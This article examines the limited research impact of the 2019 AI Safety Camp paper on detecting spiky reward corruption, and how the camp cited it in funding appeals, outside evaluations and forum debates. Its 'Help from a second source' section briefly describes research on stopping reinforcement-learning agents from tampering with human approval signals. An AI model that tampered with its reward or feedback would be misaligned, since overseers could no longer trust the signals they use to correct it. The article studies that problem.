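The citation dates from January 2020, five months after the workshop. In *Effects of sparse rewards of different magnitudes in the speed of learning*, Vargas, Andjelic and Barati Farimani (2020) trained a simulated robot that received a reward of −1 at every step until it reached its goal and 0 once there. They then added penalties or bonuses at random steps. Penalties helped the robot learn, up to a point, while bonuses made it learn worse.

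They cite Mancuso and colleagues once, in the introduction, as an example of research that tries to detect false rewards and recover the true ones, which they say they are not attempting. The paper's method for detecting spiky corruption would not suit their experiment, because the extra rewards fall on random steps and no state has a consistently false reward.

A full citation count might include more papers, but several later works on corrupted rewards, from 2019 to 2026, make quite different assumptions.

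### Limits on the amount of corruption

One line of research limits how much of the data is false without restricting what the false rewards look like. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019) allows up to C corrupted episodes, in which both the rewards and the agent's movements between states may be wrong. *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2022) instead limits the total corruption over all of training.

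Two papers from 2025 assume a limit on how much of the data is corrupted. Pollatos et al. (2025), in *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, let an adversary falsify a fraction ε of the data points and prove that the error in the final result grows in proportion to √ε. Tran, Nika and Radanovic (2025), in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning With Corruption Robustness*, let an adversary alter a fraction of the recorded trajectories a program learns from.

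These assumptions make sense if an attacker tampers with only some of the records, but they fit a permanently broken sensor poorly. In the Corners grid, once an agent has settled on the false corner, every episode is corrupt. The observed reward is 25 too high each time, so the total error reaches 25,000 after a thousand episodes. A guarantee that weakens as the corruption adds up would soon be useless to this agent.

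The spiky method targets lasting errors like this one. This later research dealt with a different kind of error, so it neither solved the problem Mancuso and colleagues were working on nor showed that their approach was mistaken.

### Help from a second source

Other researchers stayed closer to the 2017 problem but went back to richer data as the remedy. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), the agent learns from a person's approval of actions, but the action it asks about is chosen independently of the one it takes. The method assumes that any corruption adds the same amount to the person's rating, whichever action the agent asks about.

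Suppose the person would rate one action 3 and another 1, and tampering adds 10 to both. The agent sees 13 and 11 and still prefers the right action. But if tampering replaces every rating with the same number, the agent learns nothing. "Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes" concedes that many realistic forms of corruption break its assumption.

The 2017 problem was still in use in September 2026, when *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) turned the problem's impossibility argument into a game for language models. The player has two buttons, one of which gives a point, and a reporter announces the result of each press. After four rounds the reports may reverse. Either the buttons have swapped or the reporter has started to lie, and the reports alone can't show which. Nik Khah then gave the models one independently checked result, which is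 enough to distinguish the two cases.

The larger models almost always caught a lying reporter but were much worse at recognising an honest one. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, called an honest reporter a liar 38% of the time even when nothing in the game had changed. When the prompt stated the answer, it was right every time in that situation, so it could understand the question but drew the wrong conclusion from the evidence. Error rates were higher when the buttons had swapped, but Nik Khah bases the claim on the 38% figure because rules set before the experiment discount the higher rates.

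The models in this test were already old by 2026 and had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, so the figures are weak evidence of what current systems can do. The experiment does show a gap in the richer-data remedy, which works only if the agent draws the right conclusion from the extra data. Algorithm 1 doesn't have this gap when its assumptions hold.

None of these works relies on smooth rewards or isolated spikes. Researchers who continued to work on the original problem looked for better second sources of information instead of trying to do without one.

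### How the camp presents the paper

AI Safety Camp lists the team's code and paper as separate outputs. AISC2 has nine entries from eight teams, so counting entries slightly overstates the number of projects. Only two of the nine entries are papers.

The organisers sometimes use the list's comments column to note who used a piece of work. They note that a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, cited the other AISC2 paper, on AI policymaking. They also note that Krakovna included a gridworld project from the first camp in her collection of AI safety resources. For the spiky-corruption paper, they wrote only "Presented in session at AI Safety Workshop in IJCAI 2019". The organisers may have missed some uses, but their comment is consistent with the paper's few citations.

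Elsewhere in the list, they write that one AISC2 blog post probably does not stem much from work at the camp, and that they think a participant in the fourth camp would have written about as much without it. They attach no such caveat to the spiky-corruption paper, whose acknowledgements support the claim that it came out of the camp.

AI Safety Camp cited the paper when asking donors for funding. The updated version of its December 2023 case for a 10th edition lists seven titles, including this one, under "Papers that came out of the camp". The list also includes *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, a spotlight presentation at NeurIPS, and *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, from ICML. Both are leading machine learning conferences. The list gives no venues, so a donor who did not look the papers up could not tell that the spiky-corruption paper had appeared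 only at a workshop.

Remmelt Ellen, a long-serving organiser, used the same seven titles in the next appeal. In *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen also listed grants worth $1.4 million that projects had received after starting at the camp. No AISC2 project is on that list. One AISC2 team, which built a tool for seeing what a trained agent responds to, reached the final round of a grant application but did not get the grant.

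The case for the 12th edition of AI Safety Camp no longer names the paper, or any other. Both versions of the case, the camp's post on the Effective Altruism Forum and Ellen's *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* on the funding site Manifund, link to lists of outputs and put careers first. The six other papers named earlier were dropped too, so the omission does not imply a judgement of this one in particular.

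### What Arb Research measured

The organisers also paid for an outside assessment. Remmelt and Linsefors (2024), in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, reported an early result from Arb Research, a consultancy, in January of that year: the camp produced one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000. (Ellen posts on the forum under his first name.)

Arb checked the publication records of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps and found 21 who first published on AI after the camp. It removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people (7.9%) whose careers the camp might have changed. From this it estimated that 5 to 10% of participants become AI safety researchers because of the camp.

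Arb assumed that a camp of 100 people would cost either $60,000 or $300,000. If it produced five to ten new researchers, each would cost between $6,000 and $60,000. The organisers' quoted range comes from the two middle cases, which are a $60,000 camp with five new researchers ($12,000 each) and a $300,000 camp with ten ($30,000 each).

Arb tried to separate people whom the camp had changed from those already on their way, which a list of papers can't do. But its evaluation adds almost nothing about the spiky-corruption paper. Arb repeated the organisers' list of publications without judging any of them, because it considered the quality of safety research too hard to assess. Its count of new researchers didn't cover AISC2 and excluded papers from the camp projects themselves, so *Detecting Spiky Corruption* would not have counted towards the total even if AISC2 had been included.

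The rate also can't be applied to AISC2 with any confidence, because the three camps Arb studied were held online between 2020 and 2022, while AISC2 met in person near Prague in 2018. If the rate did apply, AISC2's 27 participants would have included between one and three new researchers.

Arb also had conflicts of interest. AI Safety Camp commissioned the work, and both of Arb's directors are alumni of the camp, one of them from AISC2. Arb disclosed this and gave the main investigation to someone with no ties to the camp. That reduces the problem, but an evaluator can still be reluctant to publish a harsh verdict on a paying client.

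### The dispute over counting papers

Remmelt and Linsefors wrote their post because they had no money for another camp, and it started an argument about the value of the camp's record. One commenter, Thomas Kwa, suspected that funders might have had a good reason to refuse. He pointed out that only two of the papers in the funding case were from after 2021, one in what he called a second-tier journal and the other at a workshop. He thought this was "a pretty poor rate" for a programme whose latest edition had, by his count, 52 participants.

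Kwa was asking about the camp's current quality, which a paper from 2019 could not show. He had heard from colleagues that the camp used to be good, but he doubted that it could still attract the best newcomers now that they could apply to MATS, a more selective programme that pairs them with established researchers.

Linsefors answered that the list covered only the direct output of camp projects, and that most of the camp's value came from training people. Many alumni had gone on to publish work not on the list. She agreed with Kwa that a few very successful researchers might account for most of the impact, and that counting what alumni produced later was reasonable. But she was unsure how far the most successful alumni would have got without the camp.

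Another commenter, who had taken part in the camp two years earlier and since given it €5,000, raised a different objection to Kwa's figures. The commenter argued that the camp had never produced many papers, so a low number now was not evidence of decline. If the earlier camps were good, as Kwa had heard, then the number of papers had never been a reliable sign of quality.

Oliver Habryka assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for AI safety work. In a comment that another user copied into the thread, he wrote that he felt "pretty good" about the fund's grants to past camps but expected much less of those after 2021. He had looked at the project leads for an upcoming camp and was unexcited by nearly all of their research directions. He considered funding only the few teams he liked, then recommended against funding the camp. Linsefors later replied, under the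 appeal for the 11th edition, that this was one person's opinion and that Habryka's change of mind had coincided with a sharp fall in overall AI safety funding.

Habryka's distinction between earlier and later camps matters most for the spiky-corruption paper. At AISC2, participants proposed topics and formed teams around them. By the time the camp was using the paper to raise money, the camp ran online, and research leads applied with their own projects and recruited people to work on them. A success under the earlier format is weak evidence about the later one. If Linsefors is right that the value lies in training, the paper matters mainly as a sign of what its authors learned, which readers can't judge from a title in a list.

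### What it cost, and what might have happened anyway

The project was cheap. AI Safety Camp says AISC2 cost €14,762, or €547 per participant, so the four authors' share was about €2,190. Even if the whole budget is split evenly between the two papers in the outputs list, each cost less than €7,400.

These figures leave out most of the labour. The organisers say the third camp's budget excluded their own pay. They do not say this about AISC2, but €547 per participant is about €55 a day for food, lodging and everything else, which leaves little room for salaries. The cheapest budget proposed for the 10th camp was $58,000, of which $56,000 was pay for two organisers over four months. At that rate of $7,000 a month each, two or three months of one person's work would cost about as much as all of AISC2. The figures also leave out the authors' time, including any they spent after the camp.

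Whether the money achieved anything depends on what would have happened without it. This paper would probably not exist, because its authors did not share an employer or a university and the camp gave them the occasion to work together. But Lindner was already at a university and Singh used a University of California, Berkeley email address, so at least these two might well have written other machine learning papers. Later research would have lost little without this paper, since nobody seems to have built on the spiky assumption.

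Any larger effect would be on the authors' careers. The clearest sign is that Lindner returned for the third camp, six months after AISC2, where he joined a team studying debate between AI systems as a safety method and helped to organise the event. The organisers counted seven people that year who both took part and helped to organise, five of whom had attended an earlier camp. AISC2 plausibly held Lindner's interest, but he may already have been heading for AI safety research.

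Some alumni of other camps have described how AI Safety Camp affected their careers. In the comments on the 11th funding case, Lucius Bushnaq, who went on to work at the safety organisation Apollo Research, wrote that without the sixth camp he would probably have entered the field at least a year later, and possibly not at all. JJ Hepburn, who attended the third, thought it had brought forward his full-time work in AI safety by at least 18 months. People who are grateful to the camp are more likely to write such comments, and they cannot be certain how their careers would have gone without it. The comments are still more direct evidence of impact than the title of a paper, but none of the four people who wrote *Detecting Spiky Corruption* left such a comment there.
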